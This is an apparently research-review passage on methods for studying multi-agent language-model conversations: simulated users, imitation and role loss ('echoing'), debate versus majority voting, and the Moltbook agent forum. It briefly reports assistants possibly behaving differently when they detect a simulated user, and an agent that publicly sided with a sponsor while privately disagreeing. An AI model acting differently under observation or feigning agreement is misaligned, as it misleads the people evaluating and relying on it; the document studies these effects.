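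If an assistant detects that a user is simulated, it might respond more carefully, as if in a test, or less warmly, as if the user's distress were fictional. Long and Teplica's game showed that just telling a model who its partner is can change its choices. Kang and colleagues also worry that if an assistant's internal activations distinguish simulated users from real ones, training could improve its behaviour only with the simulated ones.

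To look for this, a researcher can have a model rewrite a real user's message with the same content, then give the target each version after the same history. The replies could differ because the target recognizes that a model wrote one of the messages, or because the wording changed. To help separate these causes, the researcher can also vary whether the target's system prompt calls the user a person or a model, independently of the message, as when comparing partners.

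### A small human check

Researchers need to repeat only some of the simulated conversations with people. Zhou and colleagues suggest using simulators to compare agents broadly, then having people complete a smaller set of tasks that covers each domain and includes easy and hard ones.

1. Choose the targets that the conclusion depends on: the two closest in the simulated ranking, plus the highest and the lowest. Include the condition with the strongest drift and its control.
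2. Recruit people who resemble the intended users. If the claim is about 14-year-olds, adults from a survey site won't do.
3. Let participants bring a problem they really want to solve, and have them write down their goal first. Give the simulated user the same goal, so that both sides start from the same information.
4. Assign people to tutors at random, with the same system prompts, turn limit and way to stop as in the simulation. Run fresh simulated conversations alongside.
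5. Compare the users' messages first (length, early disclosure, thanks, pushback), then the tutor's praise at the same turns, then whether the student solved the problem. Ask participants to rate the tutor, and have people check some of the judge model's scores.
6. Compare one half of the participants with the other half. Their disagreement shows how large a gap can be before it says anything about the simulator.

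Several people should do each task, because people vary a lot. Dou and colleagues compared 34 pairs of people, with both members of a pair working on the same maths problem with the same assistant. In 35.3% of the pairs, only one person got the right answer. A researcher needs about 90 independent human conversations to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap as large as the one between 63.6% and 77.8%, if the simulated rate comes from a very large number of runs. Reusing the same people or problems raises that number. At the $5.33 Dou and colleagues spent per tutoring conversation, 90 would cost about $480.

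Suppose the check gives these invented praise scores at turn 20.

| | Simulated students | Real students |
|---|---|---|
| Tutor A | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| Tutor B | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| Tutor C | 0.40 | 0.30 |

The tutors rank in the same order with simulated and real students, but their scores differ. If the differences between tutors with real students are larger than chance would explain, the researcher can say that A praises students more than C does. The researcher can't say that A's praise score reaches 0.80 with real students, or that the gap between A and C is 0.40, because the gap with real students is only 0.15. Any threshold, such as "unsafe above 0.5", has to use the scores from real students. Multiplying future simulated scores by a correction factor is reasonable only if the factor also works for tutors that the researcher didn't use to calculate it.

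Three tutors can be ranked in only six ways, so the rankings from simulated and real students would match by chance one time in six. Agreement across more tutors is better evidence. If the rankings disagree by more than chance would explain, the simulated comparison shouldn't be used to choose a tutor, even if the average levels match. If a developer later trains a tutor on the simulated students, the developer has to repeat the check. Suh and colleagues' assistant gained 20 points with the simulated user it was trained on, but people showed no clear preference between it and the original.

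## Detecting imitation and loss of role

A simulated student can match real students for a few turns and then begin to sound like the tutor. It may have copied the tutor's words, such as "let's break this down", adopted the tutor's opinion or mood, or taken over the tutor's role and started explaining the maths. Any of these can happen without the others. For example, a simulated student that writes "let's break this down, because I'm totally lost" has copied the tutor's phrase but is still playing the student.

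| What the speaker adopts | What to measure | What can look the same |
|---|---|---|
| Words and style | How much likelier a word or sentence pattern is just after the partner has used it | Habits from shared training, or a subject that calls for those words |
| Opinion or mood | Answers to private questions, or a judge's mood scores at each turn | Both speakers returning to the same default, or reacting to the same event |
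| Role | Whether the speaker still pursues its own goal from its own position | Swapped role labels, or a prompt that describes the role badly |

### Which speaker follows the other

A similarity score is the same in both directions, so it can't show who imitates whom. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Lee use a directional measure in *Chameleons in imagined conversations* (2011). For a feature such as an exclamation mark,

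B's imitation of A = P(B's reply has it | A's message has it) − P(B's reply has it)

Suppose the tutor uses an exclamation mark in 70% of its replies to messages that contain one, and in 50% of all its replies. Its imitation score is the difference, 0.20. If the student's figures are 45% and 40%, the student's score is 0.05, so the tutor imitates the student more than the student imitates the tutor.

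The score also depends on how often A uses the feature. The formula can be rewritten as

P(A's message lacks it) × [P(B has it | A has it) − P(B has it | A lacks it)]

Suppose the tutor uses an exclamation mark in 30% of its replies to student messages without one, and in 80% of its replies to messages with one. Its score is 0.25 if half of the student's messages contain an exclamation mark, but 0.05 if nine in ten do. The researcher should therefore report both conditional probabilities as well as the score.

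Two speakers may also use the same words because they are discussing the same subject. To check this, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Lee compared each message with the immediate reply and with a reply two turns later. The subject had usually not changed by the later reply, but its link to the original message was weaker for all nine families of function words, such as articles and pronouns, so the subject alone can't explain the imitation.

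Their data came from film scripts, and the characters imitated each other even though screenwriters had written both sides. A language model that writes a whole dialogue by itself might well produce the same pattern, so a time lag doesn't prove that a second model had any influence. The solo-written tutoring dialogue from the monologue control is a useful comparison.

Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025), in *Do language models accommodate their users?*, replaced one speaker in existing human dialogues with each of 16 models. The other speaker couldn't adapt to the model because their messages were fixed. The models' replies usually resembled the previous message more than a random utterance did, and often more than the original human reply did. Chat-trained models generally imitated less than base models.

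Some of this apparent imitation was just infrequent use of quantifiers, such as "some". The researchers scored similarity as 1 − |a − b| / (a + b), where a and b are the two speakers' values. The largest base Llama model used fewer quantifiers than people did, whether or not the previous message contained one. Only 27% of previous messages contained a quantifier, so a model that rarely uses them will often match its partner by accident.

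Blevins and colleagues also compared each model's first reply with all five earlier messages. On most measures, the reply resembled the messages of the person the model had replaced more than those of the other speaker. A test of imitation should therefore account for earlier messages from the model's own side of the conversation, since the model may be continuing their style.

### The shuffled-conversation baseline

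Random utterances are a weak baseline because they usually concern another subject. A better one applies the placebo for contraction at every turn, comparing A's reply in one conversation with B's reply in another on the same topic. Any similarity between these two must come from something other than influence, such as shared training, the topic or the stage of the conversation. With i and j for two different conversations,

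effect of sharing a conversation = average similarity(Aᵢ, Bᵢ) − average similarity(Aᵢ, Bⱼ)

Suppose the similarity is 0.82 within conversations, 0.75 between conversations on the same topic, and 0.50 between random texts. Compared with random texts, the speakers seem to have converged by 0.32, but only 0.07 of that depends on their having talked to each other.

In *LLMs syntactically adapt their language use to their conversational partner*, Kandra, Demberg and Koller (2025) applied this method to grammar. They gave 17 GPT-4o agents different writing styles and had every pair discuss what makes a good day. For grammatical patterns in the second half of a conversation, they checked whether the other speaker had used them in the first half, then made the same check against a speaker from another conversation. For a pattern of average frequency, the odds of finding an earlier use were about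 22% higher within the same conversation, so the agents did influence each other's grammar, though only modestly. The figure for human telephone conversations was 26%, which is not clearly different.

In a further test, Kandra and colleagues followed two of the agents through 506 conversations and found that their grammar grew steadily more similar. This result is weaker because it has no shuffled baseline. If the style instructions fade, both agents will return to GPT-4o's usual grammar and converge without copying each other. Comparing each agent's late messages with late messages the other agent sent to different partners would test this.

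Sometimes the baseline leaves most of the similarity unexplained. *Analysing Cross-Speaker Convergence in Face-to-Face Dialogue* (2024) compared pairs of people who had described unfamiliar objects to each other with artificial pairs, made up of people who had described the same objects in separate conversations. The real pairs shared far more expressions, so the objects alone did not explain the overlap.

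Shuffling can also hide a real influence. If a gushing student makes the tutor gush in every conversation, the tutor from conversation 3 will sound as much like the student from conversation 7 as like its own student, and the subtraction will give zero. To detect this constant influence, the researcher has to compare the tutor's replies to different kinds of student, as in a crossed design.

Another version keeps both speakers and changes only the order of their turns. *A Discriminative Acoustic-Prosodic Approach for Measuring Local Entrainment* (2018), a study of speech, divides each speaker's turns into three blocks and pairs blocks from different parts of the conversation. If the similarity disappears in these pairs, it depended on when the speakers said things as well as on who they were.

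### Opinions and moods

A model may agree with its partner out of politeness, so the researcher should ask the model for its opinion in a separate call, as Luo and Laban do with their persona questions. The shuffled baseline matters here too, because copies of a model often share a default opinion. In *Examining Identity Drift in Conversations of LLM Agents*, Choi, Hong and colleagues (2024) had nine models discuss 36 personal themes and found that the larger models' responses to personality questionnaires changed more. But each model talked to a copy of itself, so the results can't show which side influenced the other.

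Anthropic looked at mood matching in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview. Claude Opus 4.6 played the user in 30 conversations for each kind of situation that had led Claude models to express negative emotions. When the user was distressed, Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 sometimes became highly emotional. Later models, including Mythos Preview, generally stayed calm and supportive.

The older models also became distressed when users kept criticizing them for a failed task. They apologized normally at first, then sounded more upset with each turn. Anthropic attributes this to the models amplifying their own emotional state, which is different from copying a user's distress. Checking which earlier message the model's mood follows could help separate the two. It should follow the user's latest message if the model is matching the user's mood, and the model's own previous reply if the model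 is amplifying its own.

Every target faced the same user model, so the difference between generations probably lies in the targets. But the simulated user could react, and may have pressed harder once a target became upset. Sending the same recorded messages to old and new models would keep the user's side the same. The sample is also small. Even if a model matched the user's distress in none of 30 conversations, the true rate could be almost 10%. Mythos Preview did sometimes mirror distressed users during training, with remarks such as "I feel sad about your situation".

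### When customers talk like sellers

The largest study of role loss is *Echoing* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues, 2025), from Salesforce. A customer agent negotiated with a seller agent over a hotel room, a car or industrial supplies. Each agent had its own goals, private information and software tools. The researchers paired 22 customer configurations with three sellers, for 66 pairings, and ran more than 2,500 conversations. GPT-4o judged from the transcripts whether either agent had adopted the other's role.

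In one conversation, the customer repeated the hotel's booking confirmation almost word for word, then added, "We look forward to welcoming you to the Business Center Hotel!"

Echoing rates ranged from about 5% to 70%, depending on the model and the kind of deal. As a customer, GPT-4o echoed in 58% of car sales but only 17% of supply negotiations. Gemini 2.5 Flash echoed in 64% to 73% of conversations across all three settings, compared with 2% to 10% for GPT-5. In medical consultations, most models echoed much less or not at all.

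About 93% of all runs ended in a completed deal, and the researchers looked for echoing only in those. Measuring only the success rate would therefore have missed every case they found. The price can also be misleading, because a customer that loses its role may still get a better deal. In one run, a car dealer offered a vehicle for $35,500 plus $500 for a backup camera. The customer replied as though it were the dealer, offering to include the camera and keep the total at $35,000. The dealer accepted, which saved the customer $1,000.

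Echoing began at turn 7.6 on average. Shekkizhar and colleagues suggest that attention to the instructions may decay as the conversation grows. But the conversations lasted only about nine turns, so by turn 7.6 the deal is often closing and the seller is starting to write confirmations. The customer then has little left to negotiate, and the confirmations are easy to copy. Adding neutral discussion before the deal would help separate the effect of length from the effect of closing.

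Customers echoed more often than sellers. The researchers think this is because developers train models to serve customers rather than act as them. That is plausible, but they tested many more customer models than seller models, and they describe the three seller models as low-echoing. A fairer comparison would use only models that played both roles against the same partners.

Reasoning before each reply made little difference to the echoing rate, which was 37.7% without reasoning and about 33% at low, medium and high effort. Changing the prompt didn't solve the problem either. The shortest version only named the role, a longer one described the customer's aims, and the strongest added that the customer was not responsible for the hotel's success. Gemini 2.5 Flash echoed in at least 64% of conversations with every version.

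Changing the reply format worked better, reducing echoing to 9%. Each agent had to fill in two fields, one stating its role and the other containing its message, and the script passed on only the message. This test covered GPT and Claude Sonnet models but not Gemini, whose Flash model had the highest rates, so the 9% isn't comparable with the 70% maximum.

### How far to trust the judge

GPT-4o agreed with human reviewers on 91.1% of the conversations they checked. Shekkizhar and colleagues give the sample size as 150, but no whole number of agreements out of 150 gives 91.1%. All their published figures fit a sample of 90 with 82 agreements. In that case, the reviewers confirmed echoing in 39 of the 45 conversations GPT-4o had flagged and found it in 2 of the 45 it hadn't flagged.

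Other judges gave higher rates. On a separate sample, GPT-4o flagged 28% of conversations and three other models flagged 38–46%. The researchers infer that their own rates may be too low. The human check points the other way. Applying its results to the 28% gives

0.28 × 39/45 + 0.72 × 2/45 ≈ 0.27

People would therefore probably have found about as much echoing as GPT-4o did, and the other judges may be flagging too much.

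### What happened when the labels changed

Luo and Laban tested the role labels directly. In the plain format, the client read a shared transcript whose labels didn't necessarily match its point of view. In the relabelled format, the labels were SELF and PARTNER. The personas, models and settings were the same in both. The table gives the share of plain-format conversations in which human annotators found echoing.

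| Client model | With GPT-4o mini | With DeepSeek V3.2 | With Qwen-Plus | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 82% | 63% | 57% | 67% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 12% | 41% | 24% | 26% |
| Qwen-Plus | 9% | 33% | 19% | 20% |

After relabelling, the annotators found no echoing in any of the nine pairings. Since nothing else had changed, the format must have caused most or all of the echoing in this setup. But with the same plain format, GPT-4o mini clients had more than three times the echoing rate of Qwen-Plus clients. When the table is analysed as a crossed design, the client model accounts for 79% of the variation, the responder for 6% and the pair for 15%, part of which is noise. Some models are apparently much more prone than others to echo when the transcript is faulty.

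The zero should be treated with caution because the judge model still flagged 3–24% of the relabelled conversations. People rejected all of those flags, although they had agreed with 97% of the judge's flags on the plain conversations. The judge may have been detecting mild cases that people let pass. To test whether people's standard had shifted, new annotators could label a mix of both formats without knowing which is which.

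Relabelling had a much smaller effect on persona drift, as measured by the private questions. Average drift fell by 0.006 to 0.042 on a scale from 0 to 2, and for one model the change in its stated motivation was not significant. A client can therefore keep its role while its description of itself changes.

### Labels, training or feedback?

Luo and Laban's three explanations for echoing predict different results. If wrong labels are the cause, correcting them should stop the echoing even with the same partner. If assistant training is the cause, a model playing a customer should slip out of role even when its partner follows a script. If small slips by one model lead to more slips by the other, echoing should become rarer when the partner can't react.

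Shekkizhar and colleagues argue that echoing comes from a fundamental mismatch in the models rather than poor design. One detail of their code supports this. The script adds each reminder of an agent's identity at the last "assistant" message in that agent's history. Each agent's own messages were therefore probably labeled correctly, in which case swapped labels can't explain the echoing.

The reminder failed mainly because of its placement. The agents treated it as part of their own writing and began to print it in their replies. Leins and colleagues avoided this by using reminders that didn't stay in the transcript.

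However, the study doesn't rule out the setup as a cause. The prompt variants changed only the opening description of the role. The rest of the hotel customer's instructions stayed the same, including a mention of a commission and the line "You have flexibility in pricing and room assignments", which sounds like an instruction to hotel staff. The strongest prompt told the customer it was booking for itself, while the instructions below still told it to book for a human. Even the term "customer agent" could mean someone who works in customer service.

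Some of the echoing may also occur because an agent mistakes who its partner is. One customer agent told the hotel, "I've saved that offer for you", and asked whether it could assist with anything else. A hotel employee might say this, but so might a booking assistant talking to its own client. The agent was booking for a human, had a tool for saving offers, and presumably saw the hotel's messages labeled "user", as a client's messages normally are. Another customer agent wrote in its reasoning trace that "the user" wanted a hotel room. Both agents may have mistaken the hotel for their client, which doesn't require any imitation.

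*Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (Jeong, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that a model can drift from the user role without feedback. The researchers had Qwen 3.5 9B reflect on the same conversations from the user's side and from the assistant's, then used the average difference between its activations as a "user role" direction. Qwen then played the user in 100 conversations in which the assistant's messages followed a recording. Its activations moved away from the user role over successive turns with all four persona prompts.

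The recorded assistant couldn't react, so mutual feedback can't have caused this decline. The growing length of the text could have caused it, or reading so many assistant messages. The user role can also weaken without a role swap. In a separate test, Jeong and colleagues found only a moderate correlation (0.43) between this measure and how closely simulated users resembled real ones.

Together, the studies make it likely that format and training both contribute to echoing. Luo and Laban show that labels alone can determine whether echoing is frequent or absent, at least in advice-seeking conversations with three models. The Salesforce results show that echoing can occur even when the labels are probably right. Neither study shows how much feedback adds.

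### The order of checks

Researchers should start by reading the raw text that each model received at an early turn and a late one. They should check that each speaker's messages have the right label, that the system prompt is still there, and that a stranger reading the prompt would know which speaker the model is meant to be.

The next step is to vary the labels. The researcher can take one history from just before a typical slip and present it to the customer model in four formats: the usual "assistant" and "user" labels, those labels swapped, SELF and PARTNER, and BUYER and SELLER. If the customer offers to sell the car in 40% of its replies under the usual labels but in 2% under BUYER and SELLER, the label "user" is probably misleading it. If the rate is 40% under all three correct formats, the labels aren't the main problem.

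Giving each model private facts helps the researcher tell whether a model has only borrowed the other's words or has lost its role. Suppose only the customer knows that it can spend at most $150 and needs a quiet room, and only the hotel knows that room 204 faces the street. A customer that adopts the hotel's polite phrases but still holds out for a quiet room has kept its role, but it has lost that role if it starts recommending room 204. The researcher can also ask the customer in a separate call who it is and what it needs. If it answers correctly but goes on talking like the hotel, it still has the information and isn't acting on it. If the customer mentions the street noise before the hotel does, it may have guessed, or the script could be leaking the hotel's prompt to it.

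Measuring which model slips first is worthwhile only after that. The first slip in a transcript is a clue, but the other speaker may have prompted it, as a hotel's confirmation does. To test for influence, the researcher can insert a slip by the customer at turn four in a random half of the conversations, then count how often the hotel starts talking like a customer in the next few turns. The researcher should also insert a slip by the hotel in other conversations. If the hotel loses its role in 30% of conversations after a customer's slip and in 5% without one, the slip is spreading. If the rates are the same, each model is losing its role without the other's influence.

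## Finding what the exchange contributes in debates

Researchers who have models debate usually credit the discussion with making the final answers more accurate or with changing the debaters' opinions. Both effects can occur without the debaters influencing each other. A group may be more accurate because a majority vote cancels out individual mistakes. A debater may return to the model's usual view, or back down because its assigned role gives it a reason to.

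### Five agents that never speak

Suppose five agents answer a yes-or-no question independently, and each is right with probability 0.6. The majority is right if at least three of them are:

P = 10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 = 0.683

If five agents are each right 60% of the time, independently of one another, the probability that a majority is right is 10(0.6)³(0.4)² + 5(0.6)⁴(0.4) + (0.6)⁵ ≈ 68.3%. The 10 and the 5 count the ways to choose which three or four agents are right. Voting therefore raises accuracy from 60% to 68.3% without any discussion. If a study has five agents debate, takes a vote and gets 68%, comparing that with one agent's 60% doesn't show whether the debate helped.

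Debate also uses more computation. Five agents that give a first answer and then debate for two rounds write 15 replies. A vote among 15 independent agents would be right 78.7% of the time, so a debate that was right 75% of the time would be more accurate than the vote of five but less accurate than a vote that used the same number of replies.

The researcher has to run the majority vote because its accuracy can't be calculated from the agents' average accuracy. If five agents answer independently, and each is right 90% of the time on half of the questions and 30% of the time on the other half, their average accuracy is 60%. But the majority is right on 99.1% of the first half and 16.3% of the second, or 57.7% overall, which is worse than a single agent.

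### The martingale result

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect little from discussion. In its model, each agent has a weight for every possible answer, which can be represented by balls in an urn. In a debate among five agents, one agent's urn might start with 6 balls for the right answer and 4 for a wrong one. The agent draws a ball at random, announces that answer and puts the ball back. It then reads all five answers, including its own, and adds a matching ball to its urn for each.

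If X agents were right, the share of balls for the right answer becomes (6 + X)/15. On average X is 3, which gives 9/15 = 0.6, the same share as before. More generally, let p be the agent's belief in the right answer, A its total weight and n the number of answers it reads. Then

E[pₜ₊₁ | history] = (A·pₜ + n·pₜ) / (A + n) = pₜ

A martingale is a sequence whose expected next value, given everything that has happened so far, equals its current value. The share can still change a lot in a single debate, rising to 0.73 if all five agents happen to be right and falling to 0.40 if all five are wrong, but these changes cancel out over many debates.

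The theorem is about the average agent and not the vote. In this example, a vote after one round of debate is right 67.5% of the time, slightly less often than the vote before it. The agents have all read the same five answers, so they are more likely to be right or wrong together. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, express this loss as an effective number of voters:

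effective voters = N / (1 + (N − 1)·ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between agents' answers. Five agents with a correlation of 0.5 are worth only about 1.7 independent ones.

The martingale result assumes that an agent counts every answer equally, however good the reasoning behind it, and that an agent's belief equals the average belief of the agents it reads. The second assumption holds when identical agents all read one another. It also holds when an agent rereads only its own answer, so in this model neither discussion nor self-revision helps on average. The result depends mostly on the first assumption, because agents that can't tell good arguments from bad ones have no reason to become more accurate by hearing them.

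Agents in a debate can influence each other without changing their average accuracy. If discussion corrects ten agents and leads ten others to abandon the right answer, the average stays the same. A debate study should therefore report how many agents switched from wrong to right and how many switched from right to wrong.

### What the experiments showed

Choi and colleagues tested five-agent debates on seven benchmarks. With Qwen2.5 7B, a single agent averaged 72.0%, the best debate arrangement 73.8%, and a vote with no debate 76.9%. With Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 62.0%, 69.9% and 72.4%. Voting scored highest with both models, even though it used a third as many replies as the shortest debates.

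For Qwen, the vote's entire lead over the best debate arrangement comes from two sets of calculation problems. On plain arithmetic, the vote scored 99% and the debate 76%. On the five benchmarks that didn't involve calculation, the debate scored slightly higher, with 70.3% to the vote's 69.1%.

In the arithmetic debates, the average Qwen agent got 54.0% of the problems right in round one, compared with 81.4% for a single agent. The paper defines round one as the first round after the agents have read each other's answers. The average then stayed between 48% and 54%. Choi and colleagues present these nearly flat curves as support for the martingale, but the curves start after the biggest drop, which the theory doesn't predict. Reading other agents' working may have led the model into errors. The 512-token limit on replies may also have lowered the scores, because a reply cut off before its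 final answer would presumably have been marked wrong. Counting the unfinished replies would help show how much the limit mattered.

The researchers show that the scoring software can change whether debate or voting scores higher. On grade-school maths, an earlier study's method of extracting answers gave 75.3% for debate and 67.0% for voting. When the researchers had agents write the answer in a fixed format, debate scored 88.7% and voting 94.0%.

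A more direct test of the martingale was to stop a debate and run the next round five times from the same point. On formal logic problems, when agents read only some of their peers, average accuracy changed by at most 2.3 points in six such comparisons, which fits the theory well. But when all the Qwen agents read one another, their average on the same problems fell from 49.4% to 40.5% between rounds one and five. The martingale is a good null hypothesis for a debate study, but these results don't establish that real debates follow it.

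### Dropping the assumptions

Several replies show how debate could beat voting, mostly by dropping the assumption that agents count all answers equally. Hu and colleagues did so in 2025, and *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (Yoa, Sim and colleagues, 2026) restates their theorems. In Hu's model, an agent treats each answer as evidence about a hidden concept, such as the correct reading of the problem.

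As an invented example, suppose one agent is right and three are wrong. The right answer is nine times as likely under the correct reading as under a mistaken one, while each wrong answer is twice as likely under the mistaken reading. An initially undecided agent would then favour the correct reading by 9 to 2³, or 9 to 8, although the right answer would lose a vote three to one. But if each wrong answer were three times as likely under the mistaken reading, the odds would be 9 to 27 and the right answer would lose. Whether debate helps therefore depends on how convincing right and wrong answers are, which only an experiment can show.

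*Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, January 2026) has agents weight each other's answers by stated confidence instead of counting them equally. Each agent rates its certainty from 0 to 10, and training teaches it to rate accurately and to use the other agents' ratings. In the urn example, if right answers are given with more confidence and add 1.5 balls while wrong ones add 1, the expected belief rises from 0.60 to about 0.63 in one round. If the wrong answers are given with more confidence, it falls to about 0.57. The training also rewards correct answers, so the fairest comparison for the debate is a vote among the same trained agents.

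Their other method keeps equal counting but, instead of choosing starting answers at random, draws a larger pool and picks the most varied set. This makes it more likely that at least one agent starts with the right answer, but it can also remove a correct majority. If six of ten candidates give the right answer and the other four each give a different wrong one, the most varied set of five contains just one right answer. Zhu and colleagues' proof that variety helps assumes that more distinct starting answers never reduce the chance of success. In their tests, both methods beat ordinary debate and majority voting across six benchmarks.

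Liu and colleagues drop the assumption that agents only count, and let them also add weight after privately critiquing what they have read. If the urn agent adds five balls after its critique, four of them for the right answer, its expected belief in that answer rises to (6 + 3 + 4)/20 = 0.65. The same number of balls changes the belief less in later rounds, because the urn is fuller. This would explain why debates often improve early and then stall. However, an agent might manage the same critique after seeing only its own answer, in which case the gain wouldn't come from the exchange.

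### Where the gain comes from

In October 2026, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, proposed a useful way to break down a debate's results. Some questions are recoverable, meaning that at least one agent starts with the right answer but the vote misses it. The gain over the first vote is then

gain = recovered + newly right − damaged

Newly right answers are those that no agent gave at first, and damaged answers are those that the first vote got right but the debate got wrong. In one test, four slightly altered copies of Qwen3 4B got 72.3% of exam questions right by voting, and another 11.7% were recoverable. The debate recovered 5.3 percentage points, added 0.7 points of newly right answers and damaged 2.0, for a net gain of 4.0. With OLMo 3 7B on maths problems, 3.3% to 6.3% of the questions were recoverable, but every group scored lower after the debate than in its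 first vote.

Zhao and colleagues' debates ended with a vote in which a judge model broke ties, so the judge could have caused the improvement. To check, they applied the same judge to the answers from before the debate. Average accuracy rose only from 76.1% to 76.5%, compared with 78.5% after three rounds of debate. The judge therefore doesn't explain the remaining two points, which might come from the agents' extra chances to reconsider.

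They also compared debate among four agents over three rounds with a vote over 20 independent answers, which used a similar budget. Debate scored 74.8% against the vote's 71.6% with Qwen, and 60.1% against 58.2% with OLMo. Most of Qwen's lead comes from 60 questions on morality, where debate scored 50% and voting 30%. Without those questions, the lead shrinks from 3.2 points to 0.8. The same debate method averaged 67.7% on them in five later runs, so that result is too unstable to rely on.

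A further experiment tested whether agents respond to reasons. The researchers took debates that began with both right and wrong answers and changed only the peers' messages. Three messages in favour of the right answer raised accuracy from 31% to 66%. This shows that peers influenced the agents, but not that the agents judged the reasons well, because an agent that followed its peers blindly would improve just as much.

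The researchers then removed the stated answers from the peers' reasoning and compared the effects of correct and incorrect reasoning. For both models on both benchmarks, correct reasoning moved the model towards the right answer more than incorrect reasoning moved it away. A model that blindly followed its peers should show no such difference, so this is evidence against equal counting. However, the models were usually wrong to begin with, which may have left incorrect reasoning less room to make their answers worse.

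### Role, default stance and opponent

Many debates have no right answer, so researchers measure whether the debaters' opinions change. Suppose opinions on free college are scored from −2 to +2, and a model's default stance, the opinion it gives without a role, is +1. The model is assigned a role that starts at −1 and debates an opponent at +2. After ten turns, it has moved to 0. This shift could be due to the opponent's arguments or to the model returning towards its default, because either would raise its score.

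Moving the opponent to −2 separates the two explanations, because the opponent's influence should then pull the debater down, while the debater's own default should pull it up. Brockers and colleagues' opinion experiments showed that the default is a serious candidate.

Studies also need to separate the effect of a role from the effect of the model that plays it. In *Belief Coevolution in a Social Network*, Savcisens, Dies and colleagues (2026) varied role labels and underlying models separately in networks of 48 agents that judged medical statements, such as the claim that terbutaline treats asthma. In each of ten rounds, an agent read how many of its neighbours agreed or disagreed and what their roles were.

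When all the agents ran on the same model, giving them random roles such as "chemist" or "mathematician" roughly doubled how much they changed their beliefs per round. But they often changed back, and overall agreement hardly changed. Adding versions of the model trained for different specialties had a much larger effect, raising the share of agents with the most common belief by 17 to 19 percentage points. Matching the role labels to the specialties made no detectable difference.

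The comparison somewhat understates the effect labels can have. With a single model, 65% of the runs with random roles began in full agreement, so the labels had little room to increase agreement, whereas the mixed groups began with only about 70% agreement. The agents exchanged verdicts without arguments, so the study is better evidence about conformity than about persuasion.

Savcisens and colleagues also used a control that would suit group debates. After an agent changed its belief, they measured how far its neighbours moved in the same direction and subtracted how far randomly chosen agents moved. The subtraction removes shifts that happen across the whole network, such as a general return to the default.

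Roles can have a stronger effect when they give an agent a reason to avoid disagreeing. Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues gave two agents roles in a promotion decision, a political endorsement or a paper submission. One agent's public and off-the-record positions differed in 2.8% of turns without added pressure and in 39.9% when it had a reason to please its partner. When the prompt instead included extra background supporting that agent's own side, the figure was 0.5%, so the increase wasn't caused by the longer prompt.

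In one promotion debate, the agent wrote privately that it had "publicly aligned with the committee" to honour its sponsor's influence, and that the evidence was still insufficient. A researcher who read only the public turns would have counted the agent's agreement as persuasion. The researchers point out that the private answer isn't necessarily the model's real opinion. A scenario with a powerful sponsor and a confidential channel may itself prompt the model to write a secret objection. To find out whether the role or the arguments caused the public change, a researcher could replay the same arguments to an agent without a sponsor.

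### Controls for a debate study

| Control | How to run it | Explanation it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Independent vote with equal compute | Collect separate answers until they have used as many tokens as the debate, then vote | More answers or more computing |
| Self-revision without peers | Show each agent only its own last answer, for as many rounds as the debate | A second look at the question |
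| Peer answers from another question | Keep the debate prompt, but insert reasoning about something else with the stated answers removed | Extra text and the mere presence of other messages |
| Hidden authorship | Remove the labels that show who wrote each answer | Favouring an answer because of who wrote it |
| Neutral roles | Ask for an opinion without assigning a side or a status | Instructions to defend a position or please the partner |

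The first two controls measure different things. Suppose a debate reaches 74% accuracy, self-revision followed by a vote reaches 70%, and an equal-compute vote reaches 79%. The peers' answers probably contributed about four points, but someone who only wants accurate answers would do better to skip the debate and collect more votes. Tokens are a better measure of compute than replies, since debaters also read each other's messages.

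Answers from another question can distract an agent, which would make the real debate look better than it is. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, unrelated reasoning lowered accuracy to 26%, compared with 31% for neutral messages. Testing both unrelated and neutral messages shows how much of the difference is due to distraction.

Hiding authorship matters most when agents see their own answer beside a peer's, as they did in the masking experiment described earlier. Having a third model paraphrase the answers can also hide a familiar writing style.

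A study of persuasion needs disagreement, but neutral roles, which Ko and Geiping used as a check, can leave the agents with nothing to argue about. The researcher can instead ask each agent for its opinion many times and start debates only from pairs of answers that differ. However, an agent whose first answer was unusual for its model will probably give a more typical one next time, even without a reply. The self-revision control should therefore start from the same selected answers as the debates.

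## Finding the source of behaviour in agent societies

Researchers studying a public platform for AI agents usually don't know the prompts or who is behind each account, whereas in a laboratory debate they write every prompt and know which model is speaking. If hundreds of agents on a platform begin posting about the same religion, they may have persuaded one another. But their owners may also have told them to do it, the site's instructions may have suggested the subject, the ranking may have shown them all the same post, or one person may be running several hundred accounts.

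Moltbook, a forum modelled on Reddit and meant only for AI agents, opened in late January 2026. Within days, agents there seemed to be debating their own consciousness, founding a religion called Crustafarianism and writing manifestos against humanity. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) argues that people were responsible for most of this behaviour.

*The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) warns of an "as-if" social surface, where many agents react to the same prominent posts without engaging with each other. A large population can also make agents seem attentive when each one checks the site only occasionally. In *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) found that when a post received comments, the first typically arrived within 55 seconds. If 15,000 agents each check the site every half hour, about eight check it each second on average, so a comment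 could arrive that quickly without any agent waiting for the post.

Overall statistics can't identify the source of the behaviour either. In *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026) analysed over 4 million posts and found several patterns also seen on human forums. For example, a small share of accounts produced much of the activity, and attention to a post faded with time. Agents that influence one another could produce these patterns, but so could a few spam accounts and a feed that favours new posts.

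### Owners, instructions and duplicate accounts

Moltbook's agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that keeps a language model working on its owner's computer. The owner describes the agent's personality in a file. Moltbook supplies other files, which explain how to use the site and suggest things to post. A timer called the heartbeat prompts the agent at intervals to read the feed and decide whether to post. The owner can also tell the agent to post at any time.

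Some of the agents' apparent customs came straight from Moltbook's files. Agents often wrote about "my human", and Li points out that one file suggested they "share something you helped your human with today". In Zerhoudi and colleagues' data, 63.4% of posts went to a community called "general", the only one named in the files' posting examples. Spam also contributed to that share, since automated messages for creating crypto tokens made up 64.1% of the posts in "general".

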